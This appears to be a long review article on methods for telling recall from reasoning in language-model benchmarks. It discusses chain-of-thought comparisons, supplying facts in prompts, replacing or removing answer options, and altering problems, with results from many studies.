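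For 83.5% of the models, ability in STEM and ability in the other subjects were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, but Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher. On a STEM question with a discrimination of 1, that difference raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 71%. Paquin and Jain describe such exceptions as models tuned for reasoning. An overall score that consists mostly of other subjects understates what these models can do in STEM.

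Such exceptions may be more common now. Qwen2-72B dates from 2024, before most developers trained models to produce long chains of thought. Paquin and Jain also tested no closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The leaderboard did not let models work through a problem before answering, so its scores do not reflect the main advantage of reasoning models.

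## Varying the time to think and the facts supplied

Models on the MMLU leaderboard all had to answer immediately. Asking the same questions under different conditions can show more about what those questions require. If a model does better when it has time to write out its working, the questions may require reasoning. If it does better when given the relevant facts, they may test recall. Either conclusion can be wrong, because thinking also helps models remember facts, and a list of relevant facts can reveal how to solve a problem.

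### A two-by-two test

A model can answer at once or after a chain of thought, and the prompt can include the needed facts or leave them out. Combining these choices gives four scores on the same questions, and the pattern of gains suggests what was holding the model back:

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Facts help a lot, and thinking adds little with or without them | The questions test recall, and the model lacks the facts |
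| Thinking helps about as much with the facts as without them | The questions require reasoning |
| Thinking helps without the facts but not with them | The model was using its chain of thought to recall the facts |
| Thinking helps only when the facts are supplied | The questions require reasoning about facts the model lacks |
| Neither helps | If the score is high, the model already had what it needed. If it is low, the questions may be too hard, the answer key wrong or the supplied facts irrelevant |

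Suppose a model takes two exams of 200 questions each under all four conditions. These scores are invented:

| | At once, no facts | Thinking, no facts | At once, with facts | Thinking, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam X | 50% | 65% | 80% | 82% |
| Exam Y | 50% | 65% | 55% | 78% |

Without the facts, thinking adds 15 points on both exams, but with the facts in the prompt, it adds 2 points on Exam X and 23 on Exam Y. Testing only without the facts would therefore make the exams seem to require equal amounts of reasoning. On Exam X, the model was probably using its chain of thought mainly to recall facts, since thinking adds little once the facts are supplied. On Exam Y, the facts alone add only 5 points, so most of the difficulty lies in using them.

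With 200 questions, the gain from thinking when the facts are supplied has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points either way, or less if we compare the answers question by question. That is precise enough to distinguish a gain of 2 points from a gain of 23, but not from a gain of 8. The test also doesn't work when scores are already near 100%. If the facts alone had raised a score to 98%, thinking could have added at most 2 points.

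Most studies vary only the thinking or only the facts, so their results fill in half of the table at best.

### Early results on thinking

The MMLU-Pro benchmark came out of this kind of comparison. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, tested five models with and without a chain of thought. The table shows how many points the chain of thought added:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
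| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +19.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | −0.2 | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | +1.4 | +8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | −3.9 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | −3.6 | +6.7 |

Part of the contrast arises because GPT-4o had less room to improve on MMLU, where it already scored 87.2% when answering directly, than on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 53.5%. But chain of thought still cut its errors by 41% on MMLU-Pro and only 12% on MMLU, so the new benchmark did contain more questions that benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

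This is partly due to how its designers chose the questions. They dropped every MMLU question that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, which removed 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added science and mathematics problems from other sources. The test still requires a lot of knowledge, though. When experts reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

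Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of model performance with and without a chain of thought, drawn from 110 papers. A chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose from 56.1% to 56.8%.

Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, but tests of common sense and reading comprehension showed little or no gain. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response.

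To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney reports a crowd of 48 and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2. The researchers had models write such plans as short computer programs, then either state the result immediately, work through the program step by step, or have a computer run it. Having a plan accounted for only part of the benefit on many datasets. Models did better when they worked through the program step by step, and in most cases better still when a computer ran it.

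The gain from thinking therefore mostly measures how much calculation and bookkeeping a question involves. Some questions require inference but little of either. The reading comprehension tests hardly benefited, though they included passages from law school admission exams, which few people would call tests of recall. MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts, showed no overall gain. A question that doesn't benefit from a chain of thought may still require reasoning, if the reasoning is short enough for the model to do without writing it down.

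### Sixteen models and a look inside them

These early studies tested models that are now old. In the more recent comparison by Wang and colleagues, telling 16 models to think step by step raised reasoning scores in 14 of them and knowledge scores in 9. The median gain was 3.6 points on reasoning, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.008), and 0.1 points on knowledge (*p* = 0.60).

The reasoning gain was uneven across benchmarks. Gemma-3-27B's score rose from 47% to 85% on MathQA and from 58% to 81% on PubMedQA, and these two benchmarks accounted for more than four-fifths of the rise in its average. Its score on GSM8K fell by a point.

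GSM8K problems clearly take several steps, so the lack of a gain probably reflects the baseline. Wang and colleagues compared an explicit instruction to think with no instruction, but models can write out their working without being told to. When Sprague and colleagues used immediate answers as the baseline, they found very large gains from thinking on the same problems. Gains on MMLU-Pro also depend on the baseline. GPT-4o gained 19 points over direct answers, while Gemma-3-27B gained 0.3 points over no instruction. A small gain may therefore not be a sign of recall if the model was already writing out its working without the instruction.

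Some of the knowledge scores are also odd. GPT-OSS-20B got only 52% on SciQ without the instruction and 81% with it, while much smaller models got around 90% without it. Trouble with the answer format is a more likely cause than a lack of basic science knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also looked for differences in how models process knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. They began by measuring two properties of Qwen2.5-7B just after it had read a question: how widely it spread its attention over the text, and what share of the numbers in its internal state were close to zero. That share varied between benchmarks, but adding the word "Answer:" to the end of every prompt shrank the differences and changed how the benchmarks ranked. With or without the added word, the share did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

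They next measured the model's attention as it wrote. The attention fluctuated more before wrong answers than before right ones, on a science knowledge test as well as on mathematics and logic. This could help spot errors, but it doesn't separate recall from reasoning.

The best internal evidence is still the linear probe, which did better on the knowledge benchmarks than on the reasoning ones. The researchers had used different prompts for the two groups, but the contrast remained when they swapped the prompts. On the reasoning benchmarks, they also found that a question with its correct answer and the same question with a wrong answer produced more similar internal states than on the knowledge ones. They note that this may be because wrong options in mathematics and logic tend to be near misses with similar wording.

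These findings are all associations. Wang and colleagues did not alter the models' internal states to see whether the answers changed, so the measurements can't establish that a model recalled one answer and reasoned its way to another.

### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

Developers now sell many models in versions with and without a long chain of thought. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared such versions on seven benchmarks. It classed MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as tests of knowledge recall, although Wang and colleagues had classed both as reasoning tests.

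Their results can't settle which label is right, because they measured value for money. Their score is

score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

A gain of 5 percentage points for five times as many tokens scores 1, which counts as breaking even. By this measure, thinking was most worthwhile on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and scored low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

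But a low score has several possible causes. If thinking raises accuracy from 80% to 90% and uses 20 times as many tokens, it halves the errors but scores only 0.5. When Wani and colleagues moved GPT-5.2 from medium to maximum effort on MMLU-Pro, its accuracy rose by 1.5 points while its score fell from 1.33 to 0.30. They acknowledge that a strong baseline also leaves little to gain. Scores on GPQA Diamond were not all low, since GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 1.15.

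The comparison helps in deciding when thinking is worth paying for. The gain in accuracy from thinking is a better guide to what a question tests than the score, but the gain also depends on how much working the "non-reasoning" version writes in its ordinary reply.

### Thinking also helps recall

Wani and colleagues argue that the scores are low partly because extra thinking can't reliably recover missing facts. This is true of facts a model never learned, but models also store many facts that they can't produce on demand, and thinking often recovers those.

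Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the text of the article up to the point where the fact appears, then asked it to continue the text or to answer a question. They did not let it think first. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts on either task.

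A fact had to pass a harder test to count as known. Without the article, the model had to do equally well on each of four questions, two in each direction. For example, it might be asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without thinking. Across the models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. Thinking helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reversed the order in the article.

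The strict definition of knowing makes failures look more common, because a model that gets three of the four questions right still fails. But the same standard applies with and without thinking, so it doesn't explain why models recover some answers when they think. Some of those answers may be inferences, since a model could narrow down the bands from Manchester in the early 1990s without retrieving the fact itself. The study can't rule this out for stored facts.

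Thinking can improve recall enough to make exam results misleading. If a model can't directly recall 30% of the facts on an exam, but recalls half of those after thinking, its accuracy rises by 15 points. This matches the gain on Exam X, and it could happen even if every question only asked for a fact.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar effect on trivia. They tested three open reasoning models normally and with an empty thinking section, which made the models skip the chain of thought. This lowered scores on two sets of factual questions by an average of 6.9 points. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, thinking added 13.7 points on TriviaQA and 14.2 on the competition problems in MATH. Judged by these gains alone, TriviaQA would seem to require almost as much reasoning as MATH.

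That comparison probably understates the benefit for mathematics. Olmo still got 72% on MATH with an empty thinking section, which suggests it did some of its working in the answer. GPT-OSS-20B gained much more on MATH (26% to 81%) than on TriviaQA (45% to 60%). The empty section may also have hurt recall by putting the models in a situation they weren't trained for.

Adding the words "think step-by-step" to the usual prompt raised factual scores by another 0.8 points on average across four models, including GPT-5.2. The gain was small, but three of the four models did no better on MATH with the same words added. Ma and Hewitt infer that training on mathematics and code had already taught models to reason well about mathematics, but not to recall facts as well as they could.

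They then trained GPT-OSS-20B to think before answering trivia questions, rewarding only correct answers. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60% to 70%, while its average chain of thought grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner. A chain of thought can help a model recall a fact without containing an argument.

### Selecting questions by their gain from thinking

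This complicates collecting reasoning questions by checking which ones benefit from thinking. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 15,567 questions from ten science benchmarks. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort and kept the 1,260 that at least one model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort.

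Some questions will pass such a filter by luck. A model that guesses blindly among four options both times has a 19% chance of being wrong and then right (0.75 × 0.25). But luck doesn't explain the whole selection, because the gap between GPT-5's low-effort and high-effort scores grew from 3 points on the full set to 12 on the selected questions, and GPT-5 had played no part in choosing them.

Li and colleagues also reviewed a sample and attributed 90% of the low-effort failures to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. This is reassuring, though it could be hard to tell whether a model hasn't yet recalled a fact it knows or hasn't yet taken a reasoning step. About 93% of the selected questions contained numbers that imply calculation, which fits the pattern Sprague and colleagues found.

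The filter kept only 42 of the 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions and 41 of the 448 GPQA questions. The rest are not necessarily recall questions. Low effort still allows some thinking, so many of them may require reasoning that these models could do quickly, and others were too hard at either setting.

### Supplying the facts

Li and colleagues also varied the facts, using a procedure they call KRUX. They gave each question to DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, then had it extract the general facts from its chain of thought, leaving out any details of the question. They put these facts before the question and gave both to a smaller model.

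On GPQA, facts from DeepSeek-R1 raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 35% to 47% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 28% to 44%. When a model received facts from its own chain of thought instead, its score hardly changed. So the benefit came from the content of DeepSeek-R1's facts rather than from having a list of facts in the prompt.

The researchers also trained versions of both models on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to mathematics and science questions. This makes it possible to fill in something close to the two-by-two table, with reasoning training in place of time to think:

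| | Original model, own facts | Trained model, own facts | Original model, R1's facts | Trained model, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on GPQA | 34.2% | 40.8% | 47.2% | 54.5% |
| Llama on GPQA | 29.1% | 39.4% | 43.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen on MMLU-Pro | 59.0% | 65.7% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Llama on MMLU-Pro | 47.7% | 63.8% | 60.5% | 72.7% |

On GPQA, the training raised scores by about as much with DeepSeek-R1's facts in the prompt as without them (7 points for Qwen and 10 or 11 for Llama). This is what we would expect if the training improved the models' reasoning as well as their recall. On MMLU-Pro, adding the facts reduced the gain from 7 points to 3 for Qwen and from 16 to 12 for Llama, so part of the gain without them may have come from the training helping the models find those facts. But even with 1,400 questions, reductions of this size could be due to chance.

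The table also only approximates the test, because the original models wrote out some working too, and the science solutions may have taught the trained models new facts.

Li and colleagues dealt with the last problem by training other versions on mathematics alone. Giving the original Qwen facts from the mathematics-trained version's chains of thought raised the original's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 64%. But when the researchers quizzed both models on those facts, each scored about 82%. The original could already recall most of the facts when asked directly, but hadn't recalled them when a problem required them. Identifying the relevant facts is part of solving a problem, and it isn't clearly either recall or reasoning.

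### How supplied facts give away the solution

If a model does better on a question when given useful facts, that doesn't prove the question tests recall. Someone has picked those facts out of everything the model might have considered, so it has far fewer possibilities to search through, even if it already knew them all.

The supplied facts can also spell out the steps. For a problem that involved doubling an amount and converting cups to gallons, the extracted facts were that a gallon is 16 cups, that doubling means multiplying by two, and that converting to a larger unit means dividing by the number of smaller units it contains. Although each fact is general, a model that follows all three has only the arithmetic left to do.

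Other facts come close to giving the answer. One GPQA question asks which of four structures plays no part in a gene therapy. According to two of the facts from DeepSeek-R1, R-loops are not directly involved in a key process and another of the listed structures is unrelated to it. A model that understood none of the biology could use these facts to narrow the four options to two. Li and colleagues report that none of the extracted facts they checked, from 300 chains of thought, leaked the answer, but this example suggests their standard was too lenient.

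In one of two further checks, they found that a model doesn't benefit from its own facts, which they take as a sign that the facts don't contain hidden steps. This is weak evidence, because a model's own facts can only lead it to repeat its earlier reasoning, so they wouldn't help even if they contained every step. DeepSeek-R1's facts may lead it to better reasoning.

In the other, more convincing check, the researchers mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject and shuffled them. On MMLU-Pro, the original Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's fell from 12.8 to 10.4. Much of the benefit remained when the models had to find the relevant facts. But any facts that described a step were still in the prompt, so the extra facts made these hints harder to find without removing them.

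A stricter test would supply a textbook chapter on the topic, or facts that experts had chosen without seeing the question. The model would have the knowledge but would still have to decide how to use it. If its score rose as much as it did with the selected facts, missing knowledge would be a much more likely explanation for its earlier failures.

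## Replacing or removing the answer options

Answer options, like supplied facts, can give away a solution, because a solver may only need to recognise the right answer among them. To measure how much models depend on seeing the right answer, researchers have replaced that option or removed all the options.

### The none-of-the-others test

The none-of-the-others test replaces the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct choice. Researchers give a model both versions of each question and compare the scores. For example, if a question asks for the chemical symbol for gold and offers Au, Ag, Fe and Cu, the test replaces Au. A model that chose Au because it often appears near the word "gold" can no longer do so and may pick a similar option, such as Ag (silver), while a model that rejects all three remaining symbols still answers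 correctly.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues proposed the test as a way to tell reasoning from memorisation. They used 13,346 MMLU questions and an unpublished set of 950 Spanish university-entrance questions, each in English and Spanish. On average, models lost about 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the entrance questions. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, modified | Entrance questions, original | Entrance questions, modified |
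|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

DeepSeek-R1-70B lost the least accuracy, so Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that it reasons better than its ordinary score implies. But they told every model to reply with only a letter. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, so they could still think before answering, while the others had to choose at once. That time to think could explain much of the difference in how much accuracy the models lost.

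GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is well below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because exams often include "none of the others" but it is seldom the right answer. A habit of avoiding one phrase reveals little about how the model answered the original questions, so such low scores are weak evidence for their view that a low-scoring model relies almost purely on memorisation.

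The losses varied greatly between subjects. On the entrance questions, o3-mini's score, corrected for guessing, stayed at 98% in mathematics but fell from 85% to 26% in psychology and from 65% to 5% in literature. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and check whether it is among the options, but for a literature question it may have to pick the option that fits best, which it can still do when the correct answer has been removed.

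o3-mini's results may not show that the test picks out reasoning, because the model also did well in two subjects that require a lot of facts. Its score fell only from 96% to 90% in biology and from 100% to 89% in biochemistry. A model that firmly remembers a fact can reject options that contradict it.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues also see signs of contamination in the results, partly because models lost more accuracy on MMLU, which is public, than on the unpublished questions. This is weak evidence because the two sets differ in subject and difficulty. As a second sign, the researchers report that models lost more accuracy on questions in their original language than on translations, but their own averages show slightly larger losses on the translations for both sets.

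### Medical questions and faulty replacements

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the test to 100 questions from MedQA. A clinician checked every modified question and confirmed that "None of the other answers" was correct in 68 of them. The researchers gave six models both versions of those 68 questions and asked them to reason step by step before answering.

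| Model | Fall in correct answers, out of 68 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 38 |

The figures for the middle three models come from the article's text. Its table assigns the same three losses differently, with 18 for Claude, 23 for Gemini and 25 for GPT-4o. A press summary, Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, gives 18 for ChatGPT, as the text does, which suggests the text is right.

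The published 95% intervals are wide, running from about 3 to 19 points for DeepSeek-R1's loss and from 11 to 30 for o3-mini's. They are also doubtful, because every endpoint is a multiple of 1/74, which suggests the researchers calculated them from 74 questions. But the gap between the two reasoning models and Llama is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

Many medical questions ask for the best next step, and a solver can answer by comparing the options. When the best one is missing, the solver must instead judge whether the best remaining option is good enough to count as correct. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is the same.

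The clinician's check excluded almost a third of the questions, so it also matters for other studies. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong. An MMLU question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", and another option is "an embryo", the stage just before. If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", a sensible solver might well choose "an embryo".

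Tam and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which MMLU questions were suitable for the test. On average, it accepted 73% of the questions in science and technology subjects, 57% in the humanities and 50% in the social sciences. These judgements are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with people on only 72% of a sample. (The paper reports a kappa of 0.82 for the same sample, which is impossible, because kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement.)

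Sánchez Salido and colleagues used only a script to screen MMLU, removing questions with options such as "all of the above". Many of their modified questions may therefore have had another defensible answer, especially outside the sciences. This could explain some of the large losses in those subjects.

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models on the questions that passed their screening and let the models write out their working. The average score still fell from 74% to 35% when "none of the above" was the right answer. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 91% to 66%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 80% to 21%.

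### Why scores fall

One possible explanation is that the unfamiliar option simply confuses models. Wang and colleagues tested this with six small open models on the science set SciQ and the mathematics set MathQA. One version of each question replaced the correct option with "none of the above", while the other kept the correct option and added "none of the above" as an extra wrong one.

Replacing the correct option with a substitute phrase lowered accuracy by a median of 34.6 percentage points. The loss was statistically significant in all 24 comparisons (six models on two benchmarks, with and without a chain of thought). Adding the same phrase as a wrong option lowered accuracy by a median of 1.2 points, with a significant change in only three comparisons, so the phrase itself is not very distracting. On MathQA, a chain of thought reduced the loss for some models, such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo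 3, but Llama 3.1 still lost a lot of accuracy. On SciQ, it helped only a little.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on seeing the correct option, but a model that always avoided "none of the above" would produce the same pattern. Its score would not fall when the phrase was added as an extra wrong option, but it would get every question wrong when the phrase was the answer.

A simple formula separates the two causes. Suppose a model can find the answer to a fraction *f* of the questions without help from the options, and gets a further fraction *g* right only when it can see the correct option. Suppose also that when it should choose "none of the others", it avoids doing so a fraction *a* of the time. Leaving aside lucky guesses on the modified questions,

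original score = *f* + *g*

modified score = *f*(1 − *a*)

loss = *g* + *af*

A fall from 90% to 60% could mean that the model needed to see the right option to answer 30% of the questions and never avoided the new option (*g* = 30%, *a* = 0). It could equally mean that the model never needed to see the right option but avoided the new one a third of the time (*g* = 0, *a* = 1/3).

Even if we knew *a*, the test wouldn't cleanly separate recall from reasoning, because *f* includes both. For example, a model can pass with almost no reasoning by remembering that the symbol for gold is Au, while one that carefully compares four diagnoses and picks the most likely may fail.

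There is good evidence that habit plays a part. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included "none of the above", sometimes as the right answer and sometimes as a wrong one. On questions where the phrase was right, the model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (63.2% to 63.6%). Some of this gain came from choosing the phrase more often, since accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where the phrase was wrong. But the average accuracy across the two kinds of "none of the above" question rose by about 10 points, so the model had also become better at telling when the phrase was right.

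The wording of the correct option also affects scores. A Llama model of the same size chose that option 13% of the time when it was worded "Answer not found" and 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above", though the model's knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both cases.

The remaining wrong options also affect the results. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on questions whose only correct choice was "none of the above". The models selected it 93% to 100% of the time when the other choices were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. With the original wrong choices, they selected it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a general question set, but only 7% to 37% of the time on a set of legal cases. The models could clearly choose "none of the above", but they did so less often when the wrong choices were more plausible.

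Some small models often choose a famous name even when "None of the Above" is correct. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that, in such cases on the question set MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the Above" only 3.2% of the time and a widely known name 67.5% of the time. This fits the hypothesis in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) that models choose the least bad option without checking whether it is right.

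People also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. That is a loss of about a third, slightly more than the 27% o3-mini lost on MMLU. A loss of this size is therefore not peculiar to language models, and few people would conclude from it that the students had only memorised the course. The questions were different, though, so the comparison doesn't show that o3-mini is as robust as a student. Many older models lost half their score or more, and those losses are harder to dismiss.

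### Newer models

Telling a model that there may be no right answer should weaken its habit of always choosing something. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option, warned the models that this might happen and set a one-point penalty for choosing a wrong option. On questions that each model had reliably solved in their original form, Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5-mini 12.8% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%. These errors are fairly direct evidence that the models relied on seeing the answer, though for the two better models this affected no more than about one question in eight.

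*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* also removed the correct answer and allowed models to answer "none", but it reports a much wider range, with the eleven models still giving a false answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most reliable on every benchmark, with false answer rates of 21% on the school reading test RACE, 31% on MMLU-Pro, 38% on GPQA and 54% on a version of MedXpertQA with images. The rate was higher on the more specialised exams, as we would expect if a model can reject the other options only when it is sure of the answer.

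Most of the models named in these two papers are small or inexpensive, so the results may understate what the leading models can do. The results still show that the problem has become smaller in some recent models but has not disappeared.

### Removing the options altogether

Removing all the options avoids any tendency models have to choose or avoid "none of the above". In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks this way. They discarded questions that make no sense without options, such as those that begin "Which of the following", which left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. For benchmarks that normally have no options, such as GSM8K and MATH, they used multiple-choice versions whose wrong options came from other models' mistakes.

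Some of the benefit of answer options comes from guessing. The benefit that remains after allowing for guessing has been called exploitation. For example, a model that scores 60% without options should score 70% with four options if it guesses on the rest. If it scores 95%, the other 25 points are exploitation.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they were given the options before reasoning, and reasoning models gained even more. That range can't apply to every leading model, because o3 scored 77% without options and could gain at most 23 points. But nearly every model gained more than random guessing would explain.

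A long chain of thought gives a model more opportunity to use the answer options. Suppose a model must solve 2ˣ + *x* = 37 and the options are 3, 4, 5 and 6. The options show that the answer is a small whole number, and the model can try each one until it finds that 32 + 5 = 37. A model that must answer immediately can't test the options this way, and a model that sees no options has to find its own candidates.

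Only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them had a more innocent explanation: the model made a small mistake and then picked the option closest to its own answer.

The options can give away the answer even when a model can't see the question. Raman and colleagues showed models the options alone, and Qwen3-32B beat random guessing by 13 points. The weakest reasoning model did better on this test than the strongest non-reasoning one. PIQA offers two ways to achieve a practical goal, and a silly method is often easy to spot even when the goal is hidden. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on it.

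Harder wrong options reduced this problem but didn't solve it. Most models were less able to guess from the options on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even after adjusting for the number of options. But reasoning models still benefited more from MMLU-Pro's options than non-reasoning models did from MMLU's.

When the question was hidden and "none" was an option, reasoning models chose "none" 56% of the time and other models 30%, although it was right only 25% of the time. The chains of thought suggest that reasoning models often treated the exercise as a trick question. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have had the opposite tendency. Differences between models on the none-of-the-others test may therefore partly reflect how likely each model is to treat a question as a trick.

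The word "exploitation" is somewhat unfair, because trying each of the four answer options in an equation is a form of reasoning and a sensible way to take an exam. But most people who use a model don't give it a list of possible answers that includes the right one. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how well a model will solve open problems, even if every question on the exam requires reasoning.

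The size of the gap also depends on how Raman and colleagues graded answers without options. They used a program that looked for a match with the correct answer, and they left out questions whose answers the program couldn't handle. The program could still reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, and it marked some numerical answers wrong for having too many digits. Options prevent such errors by showing what form the answer should take, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with reasoning.

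One remedy is to remove the options and have a language model compare each free-form answer with the correct one. *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* found that this method agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, even when the grading model was small. Multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the human graders.

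Another remedy is to hide the options until the model has finished working through the question. Raman and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores were then a good guide to performance without options. This works best for models that can pick a letter immediately once the options appear. A reasoning model will usually start thinking again and can use the options to find the answer, unless its developer provides a way to switch the thinking off.

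The conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading evidence of the mistake it made. If the model's own answer isn't listed, it has to choose another, and that choice may have little to do with where its working went wrong.

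## Changing the problem, using new problems and checking the working

Removing the answer options makes little difference if a model has memorized the answer, so researchers have also altered questions, written new ones and examined the working behind correct answers.

### Changing the numbers or the conditions

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an arithmetic problem in which two cars set off at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The distance between them shrinks by 130 km every hour, so they meet after about 2.3 hours.

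Changing the numbers in a problem can expose a memorised answer. If the cities were 390 km apart, the answer would be 3 hours, and a model that had memorised the old answer would be wrong. But a model that had memorised the method, dividing the distance by the sum of the speeds, would still be right. Exposing a memorised method usually takes a new condition, such as having the cars drive away from each other, so that they never meet and the method fails.

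Early tests mainly changed the names and numbers in existing problems. In 2024, researchers turned problems from the MATH benchmark into short programs that could generate new versions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did something similar for GSM8K. Their benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, has 50 new versions of each of 100 grade-school problems. They tested 25 models, found that the models did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

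That conclusion has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder even for a model that has memorised nothing. When they allowed for this, the effect disappeared in four of the eight. The fact that so many models declined together is weak evidence of memorisation, because they all took the same problems and harder arithmetic would have affected all of them. However, a test built on 100 problems can easily miss a real loss of a few points.

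Later models lose little accuracy when the names and numbers change. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *GSM-SEM* that accuracy on GSM-Symbolic was lower than on the original problems by 1.3 points for GPT-5, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.2 for o3. They then changed the stories as well, so that a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour, but kept the calculations the same. With new numbers and new stories, the losses grew to between 7 and 9 points.

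Some of that extra loss comes from how Singh and colleagues chose the problems. They first gave each rewritten problem to three older models and discarded many of the problems that all three solved. They did not filter the original problems this way, so the rewritten set would have been harder even if the new stories made no difference.

### Recited solutions

RoR-Bench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, includes 158 text problems in Chinese that leading models could usually solve, many of them well-known children's puzzles. Annotators changed the conditions of each problem so that it looked almost the same but needed a different solution. They were not allowed to change only the numbers, because models already handled that well.

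| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with instruction to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 25% | 31% |
| GPT-4.5 | 81% | 27% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 21% | 28% |

Across all the models, the average loss was 52 percentage points. The reasoning models in the table did better than the others on the original problems but hardly any better on the altered ones.

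A model might treat the altered phrase as a typing error and answer the original question. To test this, Yan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the problem was correct and that the model should take it literally. This raised o1's score by 11 points and DeepSeek-R1's by less than 4, so treating the change as an error explains only part of the loss.

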